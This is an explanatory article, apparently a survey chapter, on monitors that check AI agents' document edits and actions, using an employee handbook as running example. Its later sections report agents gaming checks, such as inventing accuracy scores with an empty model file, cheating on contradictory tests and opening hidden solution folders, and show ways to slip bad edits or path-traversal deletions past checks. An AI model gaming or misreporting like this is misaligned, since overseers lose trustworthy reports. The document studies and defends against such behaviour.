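In the paper's example, a user wants to change the title of a LaTeX document from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper". The agent may change only main.tex, and the budget *B* is two lines, enough to remove the old title and add the new one. The protected fragments *P* are the author's name and the labels of two sections. If the agent deletes the author's name, it violates *P*. If it also rewrites the introduction, it exceeds *B*, even if the new introduction is as long as the old one.

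### From the instruction to the saved file

First, a model called the compiler reads the instruction and part of the workspace and proposes a contract. A program rejects the proposal if it is malformed or refers to text that is not in the files, and the model gets one chance to repair it.

A second model, the verifier, then checks the proposal against the instruction and returns its own version. It has a separate prompt, so it does not just continue the first model's reasoning. Both models could still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

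Next, an ordinary program combines the two versions into the final contract, a step the paper calls deterministic projection. The program splits long protected passages into single fragments and drops protections for files the agent cannot change. It also drops protection for any fragment the user asked to replace. Otherwise, it keeps the compiler's protections for files the agent can change, so the verifier cannot remove them by leaving them out.

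The editing agent drafts its change only after this. From then on, it cannot replace the contract with a weaker one. A preview checks the draft against the contract and computes an identifier from the baseline, the contract and the draft.

The last step is the commit, which saves the draft as the new version. It succeeds only if the identifier still matches. If a colleague has corrected the sick-pay rate since the agent read the handbook, the commit fails, and the agent has to refresh its copy or abandon the edit. The commit also fails if the draft has changed since the preview, so the saved version is always the one the program checked.

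### How the contracts performed

The main experiment used 12 editing tasks on two LaTeX templates. Each task had a planted fault, such as a deleted citation or a change to an unrelated file. The test program introduced these faults by altering the draft or the workspace between the edit and the commit. Two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task twice under each of three kinds of contract, for a total of 144 episodes. No planted fault reached the saved files.

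The agents completed 46 of 48 tasks with contracts from the compiler alone, 46 with contracts the verifier had also reviewed, and 44 with handwritten contracts. The two-task difference is too small to show that models write better contracts than people, but it does show that a careful handwritten contract is not necessarily the best one, since a very tight contract can make an agent give up on a legitimate edit.

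A larger test used 30 tasks from three other repositories and added Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third editing model. It compared five methods in 900 runs. At the reviewers' request, the researchers separately tested Git's three-way merge on the same tasks. Three-way merge compares the agent's version and the current version with their common ancestor and combines the changes if they do not conflict.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
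|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Unguarded patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from the compiler | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by the verifier | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Whole-file replacement let no faults through, but it also completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, so it is not a practical alternative.

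Git succeeded in all 36 runs in which the only difficulty was that someone else had changed the files in the meantime, which is the problem it was designed to handle. In the other 144 runs, it completed 17 tasks and saved 123 faults. Of the 180 runs, 176 ended in a merge without conflicts, but that shows only that the changes fitted together as text. Git had no information about which files the user wanted changed or which citations had to stay.

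This comparison favors contracts because the planted faults match what the contracts check. In one family of tasks the fault exceeds the line budget, in another it falls outside the write set, and so on. The results are good evidence that the mechanism blocks the faults it covers, but they do not show how often agents make such mistakes on their own or what share of real mistakes a contract would catch.

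The 900-run test was also formally inconclusive. One of the researchers' preregistered criteria required a complete contract in every run with a verifier. In one run, the verifier twice returned a protected fragment with extra escape characters, so it did not match the file, and the system stopped before any editing began. This was safe but broke the criterion, so the researchers treat the rest of the results as descriptive. They later fixed the escaping problem and ran 96 more episodes, in which the system again saved no planted faults.

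The evidence for the verifier is weak so far. In the main experiment, it brought 7 of 48 contracts closer to the permissions the task needed and made none worse, but the agents did not complete more tasks with it. In the larger test, they completed ten fewer with it than without it.

Some of the failures involved faulty contracts. In one task, the user wanted to replace the title "Dummy title", but the compiler protected a longer fragment that included the title and a comment after it. The projection program did not detect the conflict. One agent refused to make the edit. Another satisfied the contract by keeping the old title in a comment, but failed the task.

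In the follow-up study, an agent had to change the heading "What is Deep Learning?" but instead changed the same words in a comment near the top of the file. The edit stayed within two lines and preserved every protected fragment, so the preview accepted it. In three episodes of the main experiment, GPT-5 mini mistyped a citation command, and the document still compiled.

All the tasks were small, local edits to LaTeX files. A contract suits these well because most of the file should stay unchanged. If a manager asks the agent to merge two chapters of the handbook and smooth out the wording, the line budget has to be large and few sentences can be protected word for word. The contract would still keep the agent out of the other 38 chapters, but it would protect little of the text in the two being merged.

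### Rules on actions

A contract compares the old and new versions, so the monitor needs both at once. A command that deletes a folder or a database may leave nothing to compare, as in the deletion incidents users have reported. Running the command on a copy first is practical for a folder of documents, but much less so for a large live database on another company's servers. For commands like these, the monitor needs rules on the action itself, which it checks before the action runs.

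*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The software intercepts each action just before it runs, and evaluating a condition takes at most about 3 milliseconds.

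In the main test, an agent that writes and runs Python code received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. It tried to run code 422 times, and handwritten rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which matches these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the risky feature (333 of the remaining 364 is 91%). The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

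The test provides no evidence about whether the rule against deleting sensitive files works, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete them and the rule had nothing to block.

In another test, on a household robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Writing rules by hand takes time, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write some from a few examples. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs in categories the examples covered. Some misses came from rules that were too literal. For instance, a rule against deleting important configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples.

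### A rule against deleting outside the workspace

A list of forbidden places will always be incomplete, so a rule on deletion should state where deletion is allowed. Suppose the agent's workspace is the folder /work/handbook, and the source documents are in /work/sources. In the form used by Wang and colleagues, the rule could be:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run a command that deletes files.
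- **Condition:** at least one item the command would delete is outside /work/handbook, or the monitor cannot determine what it would delete.
- **Response:** stop the command.

The monitor allows a delete command only if the real location of everything the command would delete is inside the workspace.

Now suppose the agent means to empty its temporary folder but proposes this command:

`rm -r /work/handbook/tmp/../../sources`

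On Linux, `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it, and each `..` in a path means "go up one folder". The path leads from "tmp" up to "handbook", up again to "work", and down into "sources". The monitor first resolves the path to its real location, /work/sources. This is outside the workspace, so the condition is true and the monitor stops the command. A check that only tested whether the path began with "/work/handbook" would have let the agent delete every source document.

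The table compares the two checks on several commands.

| Command | What it would delete | Simple check on the start of the path | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r /work/handbook/tmp` | The temporary folder | Allows | Allows |
| `rm -r /work/handbook/tmp/../../sources` | The source documents | Allows | Stops |
| `rm -r /work/handbook-old` | Last year's handbook | Allows | Stops |
| `rm -r $TEMP/*`, where TEMP is empty | Every file on the machine that the agent has permission to delete | Stops | Stops |
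| `python cleanup.py` | Whatever the script deletes | Finds no path to check | Works only if the monitor can analyze the script |

In the fourth command, `$TEMP` stands for a folder name stored elsewhere. If that name is missing, the command becomes `rm -r /*`, which deletes files starting from the top of the disk. The monitor has to fill in such names exactly as the system would.

The monitor also has to search the folder for links that lead out of the workspace, like the junctions in the reported loss of 48,218 files. This can cause false alarms, because `rm -r` itself removes a link without deleting the files it leads to.

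The last command in the table is the hardest to check. If an agent writes its own cleanup script, as the agent in that incident did, the command that starts the script does not show what the script will delete. The monitor could stop every script it cannot analyze, but that would block much ordinary work. A better approach is to run the agent under an account that has no permission to change anything outside the workspace. The rule then adds a second layer of protection and gives the agent a clear reason for the refusal.

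Even with both layers, the agent can delete everything inside the workspace, which is another reason to store the baseline version elsewhere.

### Rules on the order of actions

Sometimes an action is acceptable only after another one. For example, an agent should look at a folder before deleting files from it. To check this, the monitor keeps a trace, a record of the agent's actions so far. When the agent proposes a new action, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace and blocks the action if the longer trace would break a rule.

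*Soteria* includes this rule for files:

∀ *c* : delete_file. ∃ *c′* : list_dir. *c′* ≺ *c*

One rule requires the agent to have listed a folder at some point before it deletes anything. Other rules require the agent to read a file or list a folder before writing, and to include a WHERE clause, which selects particular rows, in any database command that deletes data.

An agent can easily satisfy these rules without taking the care they are meant to ensure. The deletion rule is met by listing any folder, so an agent could list the temporary folder and then delete files from the source folder. A database command can meet the requirement for a WHERE clause with a condition that is true of every row.

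The language in Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can express the connection between two actions. One of their examples is:

Before(read(file = *f₁*), True, open(file = *f₂*), *f₁* == *f₂*)

This means the agent must open a file before reading it. A company could write a similar rule requiring the agent to list a folder's files before deleting the folder. The agent would then have the list, though it might still ignore the contents. The list could also be out of date if a colleague had added a file since, a problem *RevGuard* addresses by tying permission to a version.

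*Soteria* also requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. This is a liveness property, so the monitor cannot enforce it just by blocking actions. *Soteria* therefore checks for the read when it reviews the agent's plan and again when the task ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a stricter option, in which the required step must be the agent's next action. The monitor can enforce this by blocking every other action, although the agent can still end the session without taking the step.

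On 207 tasks with four models, *Soteria* recorded no broken rules. A monitor that blocks every rule-breaking action should produce this result, so the amount of work the agents still completed is more informative. Forty-three of the tasks involved files, documents and the command line. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With *Soteria*, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules.

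In customer service, enforcing rules reduced task completion less or not at all. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without their system and 100% with it, while the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Xiao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks, some of which company policy prohibited. Their monitor raised the share of prohibited tasks blocked from 32% to 98%, and the agent still completed 90% of the permitted ones, compared with 91% before. Putting the policy in the prompt instead blocked 94% of the prohibited tasks, but the agent completed only 64% of the permitted ones.

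The difference may be due to the rules as much as the tasks. Customer service policies specify the steps an agent must take and their order, so a blocked agent can usually see what to do next. File tasks are more varied, and a general rule such as "list a folder first" does little to help the agent finish.

### Deriving action rules from the request

Like fixed invariants, fixed rules on actions can block something the user wants, such as deleting a folder. In *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), a model turns each request into a plan, with conditions for every step and a list of risky patterns. For "transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the plan requires the agent to check the balance before making the transfer. If the agent tries to skip the check, the monitor blocks the transfer and reports the missing step.

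The system can reject some deletion commands outright and ask for the user's consent to others. In the paper's example, it rejects any command containing `rm -rf /`, to prevent deletion of a whole disk, and asks the user about other commands containing `rm -rf`. But the first pattern also matches `rm -rf /work/handbook/tmp`, a harmless cleanup, and neither pattern matches `rm -r -f /`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf /`. Resolving the path, as in the workspace rule, would avoid both errors.

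In 144 simulated tasks, the system reduced the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. For agents that work with code and the command line, the share fell from 88% to 40%. The agents also did their tasks better, scoring 1.9 out of 3 for helpfulness compared with 1.0. A language model did the scoring. The paper gives the agents' model as GPT-4o-mini in one place and o1 in another. If the monitored agents used the stronger model, part of the improvement would be due to the model rather than the monitor.

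Some of the remaining failures may come from the limit on retries. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets up to three attempts to revise it. If all of them fail, the agent can take its last proposed action anyway. That might be tolerable for a calendar entry, but a rule against deleting files outside the workspace would protect very little if the agent could ignore it after three failed revisions.

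## What the monitor does when a check fails

When a check fails, the monitor can log the failure, warn the agent, block the edit, repair the damage or roll the file back to an earlier version. The table compares these five responses for a case in which the agent accidentally deletes the section "Working alone" while adding a travel allowance to the handbook.

| Response | What happens to the handbook | What the monitor needs | Value after an irreversible action |
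|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The section is gone, and a record shows when | A log the agent cannot change, and someone who reads it | Shows what went wrong |
| Warn the agent | The section is gone unless the agent restores it | An agent that acts on warnings | May prevent a repeat |
| Block | The old version stays in place | Control over the edit before it takes effect | None, because it is too late |
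| Repair | The monitor puts the section back | A reliable way to work out the right result | None |
| Roll back | The whole file returns to the baseline | An intact baseline and permission to restore it | None |

If the agent emails the wrong sick-pay rate to all staff, restoring the handbook doesn't undo the email. The monitor has to block actions like this before the agent takes them.

### Rolling back

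*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, whoever restores it must have permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS initially had trouble meeting the first condition because the agent deleted the recent backups along with the database.

Even a successful rollback can destroy good work. Suppose the agent damages the handbook on Monday, a colleague corrects a phone number on Tuesday, and the monitor restores Monday's baseline on Wednesday, bringing back the wrong number. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files, restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A more cautious program, which restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the damage, kept the later edit but left the damage in place. A three-way merge removed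 the damage and kept the later edit when they were in different paragraphs. When the damage and the edit affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

In one test with SQLite, a common database program, the agent's tool made its update permanent before reporting back, so the command for canceling an update could not undo it. Writing the saved old value back worked, provided nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

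*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback for actions that affect other systems as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus compensating actions, such as refunding a payment. Few agent systems can do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects was even rarer.

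Retrying can also make things worse. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent restored to an earlier point may write its request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. In *UndoBench* (2026), simple retries after an ambiguous failure duplicated outside changes in 66% of trials with a Gemini model and 51% with a GLM model. *Atomix* (2026) handles tool calls as transactions, reversing effects where possible and filtering out duplicate requests. With faults injected at a 30% rate, it completed 57% of customer-service tasks without leftover damage, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives.

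Documents rarely need any of this if the monitor checks a draft before saving it, as *RevGuard* does.

### Blocking compared with warning

The most direct comparison of blocking and warning comes from SilentGuard, which checks the data agents read from APIs, not the edits they make. An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi built SilentGuard because an API can ignore part of a request and still report success (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, 2026). They sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently at least once. One returned a count 691 times too large.

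SilentGuard's main check is the count identity. For any two conditions *A* and *B*, a correct API must satisfy

N(*A* and *B*) + N(*A* and not *B*) = N(*A*)

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose the company has 120 staff in Leeds, 30 of them on pay grade 1, and an agent asks an API how many Leeds staff are on grade 1. A correct API returns 30. The harness then sends two more requests, for Leeds staff not on grade 1 (90) and for all Leeds staff (120). Since 30 + 90 = 120, the count passes. If the API ignores the grade, it returns 120 to all three requests, and 120 + 120 ≠ 120.

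The check misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the API counts six people on grade 10 as grade 1 because "10" starts with "1", it returns 36 for grade 1 and 84 for the rest. These add up to 120, so the wrong count passes.

SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the request. If a count fails, the harness sends the original request again. If the count fails a second time, the harness removes it from the response, sends the agent the reason, and accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two answers, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

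Dip and colleagues planted six kinds of fault and tested seven open-weight models on 36 counting questions about a catalog of 400 records. The faults persisted, so repeating a request gave the same wrong number.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers with a fault | No count given with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
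| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning plus permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning barely helped, although the agents noticed it. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 in runs without a fault, but they still reported the suspect count 64.4% of the time. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" helped a lot, but only when combined with the check. When a general caution with the same permission replaced the check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

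Permission was also unreliable. With it, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, while with SilentGuard it never exceeded 4%. Hiding the failed count also mattered. When the harness left it visible but still accepted only checked counts, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of these cases, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count.

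Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without a guard and 0.5% of the time with SilentGuard. A warning alone cut Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Luna's rose slightly with the warning, from 59.0% to 63.2%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will act on a warning.

### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Dip and colleagues estimated that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of all tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, the agent would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

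SilentGuard was less effective against unfamiliar faults. After freezing the design, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. SilentGuard cut the wrong answers from 132 to 53, but it also cut the correct ones from 84 to 41. It withheld some correct counts because the fault had affected the extra requests rather than the counts themselves.

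The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by another route. This worked well on the original faults, where 57.3% of answers were correct and only 3.0% were wrong. On the new faults, it gave 79 correct answers but 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. Dip and colleagues rejected automatic repair because a user could not tell those answers from correct ones.

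A repair can cause new damage. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write new rules for themselves after a failure, then replayed old tasks to see whether the rules helped. Of the 383 rules that failed this test, 211 fixed the original problem but broke something that had worked before. A monitor that repairs the handbook could cause similar damage. If the agent has moved the text of "Working alone" under a new heading, pasting the old section back creates a duplicate, and the two copies may later diverge. Repair is safer when the right result is certain, as when the monitor restores an altered source document from a copy with the correct hash.

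### When to block and when to warn

SilentGuard blocks a result if the failed check is unlikely to be wrong. It estimates a check's false alarm rate as

1 / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of good examples on which the check has held without exception. The formula comes from the rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has not happened yet. If the estimate is 1% or less, the harness withholds the result. Otherwise, it shows the result with a warning. SilentGuard treats exact checks as having an infinite *n*, so their estimated false alarm rate is zero and they always block.

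A learned check needs at least 98 good examples to block, because 1 / (98 + 2) = 1%. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52, which gives about 1.9%. SilentGuard therefore blocked on exact checks and warned on learned ones. There is little evidence that warning was better for learned checks. On 80 workflows, agents completed 33.5% of tasks with warnings and 32.1% with blocking.

The formula also assumes that future edits will resemble past ones. In the earlier handbook example, none of the last 200 good edits removed more than 5% of the words. The estimate is 1/202, or about 0.5%, so SilentGuard's rule would block an edit that removed 8%. But if all 200 were spelling corrections, they are weak evidence of how much a good edit would remove when the request is to shorten a chapter. The company should count only edits of the same kind, or have the monitor warn instead of block.

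A warning is useful only if the agent has something else to try. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached warnings to tool results that broke learned rules, such as a price below zero. On tasks with planted faults, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The warnings listed other tools the agent could use, and when the researchers removed this list, the gain disappeared. Dip and colleagues found that the same method left 72.2% of counts wrong in their own test, largely because a wrong count usually looks normal. Wrong counts broke a learned rule in only 3.5% of faulted runs.

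### What carries over to edits

The strongest lesson for edits is that the model should not make the final decision about whether a failed exact check matters. An agent that reports a number after learning that it is suspect might also save a draft after learning that a section is missing. The percentages do not apply to edits, because an agent asked for a number is under pressure to give one, and nobody has shown that agents ignore warnings about edits as often.

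When a monitor blocks an edit, the company still has yesterday's handbook, whereas a user has no number when SilentGuard withholds a count. The agent may also be able to correct the blocked edit. Dip and colleagues saw similar corrections when they gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5% with SilentGuard, mostly because it rejected misnamed filters and the agents could rewrite their requests.

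An "exact" check also guarantees less for edits. The count identity holds for any API that applies its filters correctly, whatever the user wants, but "every heading survives" is a good rule only if the manager wants every heading kept. SilentGuard lists but does not test a check for writes, which reads the data back to confirm that the change was saved. That check would not detect a bad edit that the software saved correctly.

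A simulated airline provides better evidence on changes to stored data. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four checks between an agent and the booking database. Before each change, a program compared the request with the records. If the request broke company policy, the program blocked it and gave a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The reasons may have contributed to the gain, but the researchers did not test blocking without them.

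Nearly all the improvement came from one check, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another check, on baggage, was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so a rule that a program can evaluate exactly may still be badly written. Blocking also left some agents stuck. On one task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. A monitor for the handbook should therefore limit the number of attempts, then pass the request to a person, with the old version still in place.

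### Intervening before a violation

All these responses happen only after a check fails. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to intervene earlier by predicting where the agent's actions will lead. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen with the stove on does not break the rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

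ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation led to another in past runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. From these probabilities, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe, given its current situation. If the chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

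The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent was safer and more productive than stopping it at the 0.5 threshold. Warnings worked better here than in the counting test, probably because the robot could still do something about the problem, such as turning off the stove.

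In a driving simulator, ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also flagged every safe scenario.

ProbGuard's predictions depend on the traces. The researchers used 30 traces per task or scenario, and they calculate that a formal guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000. ProbGuard also assumes that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, so its predictions can be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something important. It does not update its probabilities while running, so a company that switched its agent to a new model would need new traces.

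Prediction adds little for ordinary handbook edits, because the monitor can hold a draft until it has checked it. It could be more useful before an agent sends emails or deletes data on another company's servers. For example, if past runs show that the agent often deletes a storage volume after a login error, the monitor could alert a person to step in when the error appears. But the company would need enough traces of such runs to estimate the risk, and disasters like the one at PocketOS are rare in any one company's records.

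## Edits that pass the checks and lose the meaning

A bad edit can pass a monitor's checks by chance, through repeated attempts, or because training rewarded the agent for passing. In the first case, the checks don't influence which mistake the agent makes. For example, an agent might drop the "not" from an employee handbook's rule on unused leave when no check covers that word. A company can estimate how often the monitor misses such mistakes by planting ordinary ones and counting how many it catches. Retries and training make that estimate too optimistic, because both increase the share of mistakes that the monitor misses.

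### Selection through repeated attempts

Suppose the monitor stops 95% of bad edits, and the agent tries again after each refusal. If all its edits are bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An agent can get a harmful edit past the monitor without trying to fool it. Because the agent keeps proposing edits until the monitor accepts one, the process selects for errors that the checks miss.

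Real attempts are seldom independent. An agent that repeats the same mistake will pass the first time or not at all, so ten attempts are no riskier than one. But an agent that fixes only the fault reported in each refusal may pass much more than 40% of the time. For example, if the monitor reports that the heading "Working alone" is missing, the agent can restore the heading without the text below it.

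Retries also produce good edits, so their net effect depends on the request. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the share of accepted results that are correct:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt is good, *t* the chance that the check accepts a good attempt, and *f* the chance that it accepts a bad one. Suppose the monitor accepts every good edit and 5% of bad ones. On an easy request, where 90% of attempts are good, more than 99% of accepted edits are good. On a hard request, where only 5% of attempts are good, about 51% of accepted edits are good, and making more attempts does not raise that share.

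The table shows what to expect from 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, if attempts are independent.

| | One attempt each | Up to ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits saved | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| Bad edits saved | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Requests with no edit saved | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Bad edits as a share of those saved | 1.8% | 7.2% |

Most easy requests succeed on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where passing the checks is weak evidence that the edit is right. Allowing ten attempts adds about 13 good edits and 5 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad edit is less than about two and a half times the benefit of a good one, and an unnoticed error in the sick-pay rules probably does more harm than that.

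Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern on simple programming problems. As the number of attempts rose, wrong programs made up a growing share of those that passed the checks. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

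### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Surviving headings are good evidence of an intact handbook if the agent kept them while editing carefully, but weaker evidence if it kept trying until the heading check passed.

AI researchers call a related problem specification gaming, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The problem predates language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves solutions by variation and selection, had to land a simulated aircraft. It earned a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero.

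*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which selection had a similar result. A coding agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A search program generated several versions and kept the one that passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search chose a version that only looked up stored answers, and so passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

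### Training that rewards passing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If a flawed check sets the score, training can strengthen behavior that exploits the flaw.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

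In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly by training four open-weight models against a test program with known flaws. When the prompt described the flaws, the models' scores rose, but a stricter check found almost no genuine solutions. Telling the models not to exploit the flaws delayed and reduced the exploitation but did not prevent it.

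Laban and colleagues warn that developers could cause this problem by training models on DELEGATE-52. The score depends only on recovering the original document, so a model could learn to leave the document unchanged, or to keep a copy of the original in its output and restore the document from the copy. They suggest rewarding models for following the instruction as well as for preserving content.

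Edit invariants would be a poor training signal for the same reason, since an unchanged handbook satisfies every rule about what must survive.

### Gaming the handbook's checks

The table lists three bad edits that would pass the handbook's checks on headings, total length and number of citations, and pairs each with an additional check it would fail.

| Bad edit | Why it passes | Check it would fail |
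|---|---|---|
| **Filler:** the agent cuts the section on sick pay from 1,000 words to 400, then adds 600 words of general advice on health | The heading survives, and the content ratio is 1 for both the section and the handbook | A limit on words removed from the section, or a list of its figures and exceptions |
| **Emptied section:** the agent replaces the 300 words under "Working alone" with "Speak to your manager" | All 40 headings survive, and the handbook's content ratio is 0.97 | A content ratio for each section |
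| **Misplaced citation:** the agent deletes a sentence that cites the insurance policy and attaches the citation to a new rule on working hours | All 60 citations survive and lead to real files | A comparison of each citation with the sentence it supported before, with a person reviewing any new pairing |

Thaman describes a case much like the emptied section. An agent had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. The visible checker confirmed only that the report had the right fields and that the model's file existed, so the agent invented plausible scores and submitted an empty file. The submission passed every visible check but failed when a separate grader recalculated the results on hidden data.

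An agent can also pass the additional checks without preserving the meaning. If a check requires every figure in the sick-pay section to remain, the agent can put them all in one sentence that no longer explains who gets what. No finite set of checks rules out every such edit, but each good check leaves fewer easy ways to make one.

Adding checks can also backfire. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents a richer set of visible tests and measured the gap between the agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database program but grew by 25 points for a compiler, apparently because the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands at once.

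### Agents that satisfy tests instead of the task

ImpossibleBench measures how often agents put passing the tests ahead of following their instructions. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. The agent is instructed to put the specification first, so any program that passes must have violated it, which the researchers call cheating.

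The benchmark has 349 tasks based on real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems, each in two versions. One version has a single wrong expected answer, and the other has tests that contradict each other. On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the shorter problems with one wrong answer.

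A stricter prompt told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test. This cut its cheating from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the software projects.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks, but at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another benchmark for cheating in code. Because prompts have a large effect, the high rates on ImpossibleBench do not prove that newer models cheat more than GPT-5 did.

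Roth and colleagues also built a test from 89 command-line tasks that agents could complete honestly. They left the solution and the grading tests in a folder and logged whether the agent opened them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% with a general warning against unintended solutions, and in none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8% of runs) than without a warning (47.7%). It did so in 16.3% of runs when the prompt prohibited opening the folder.

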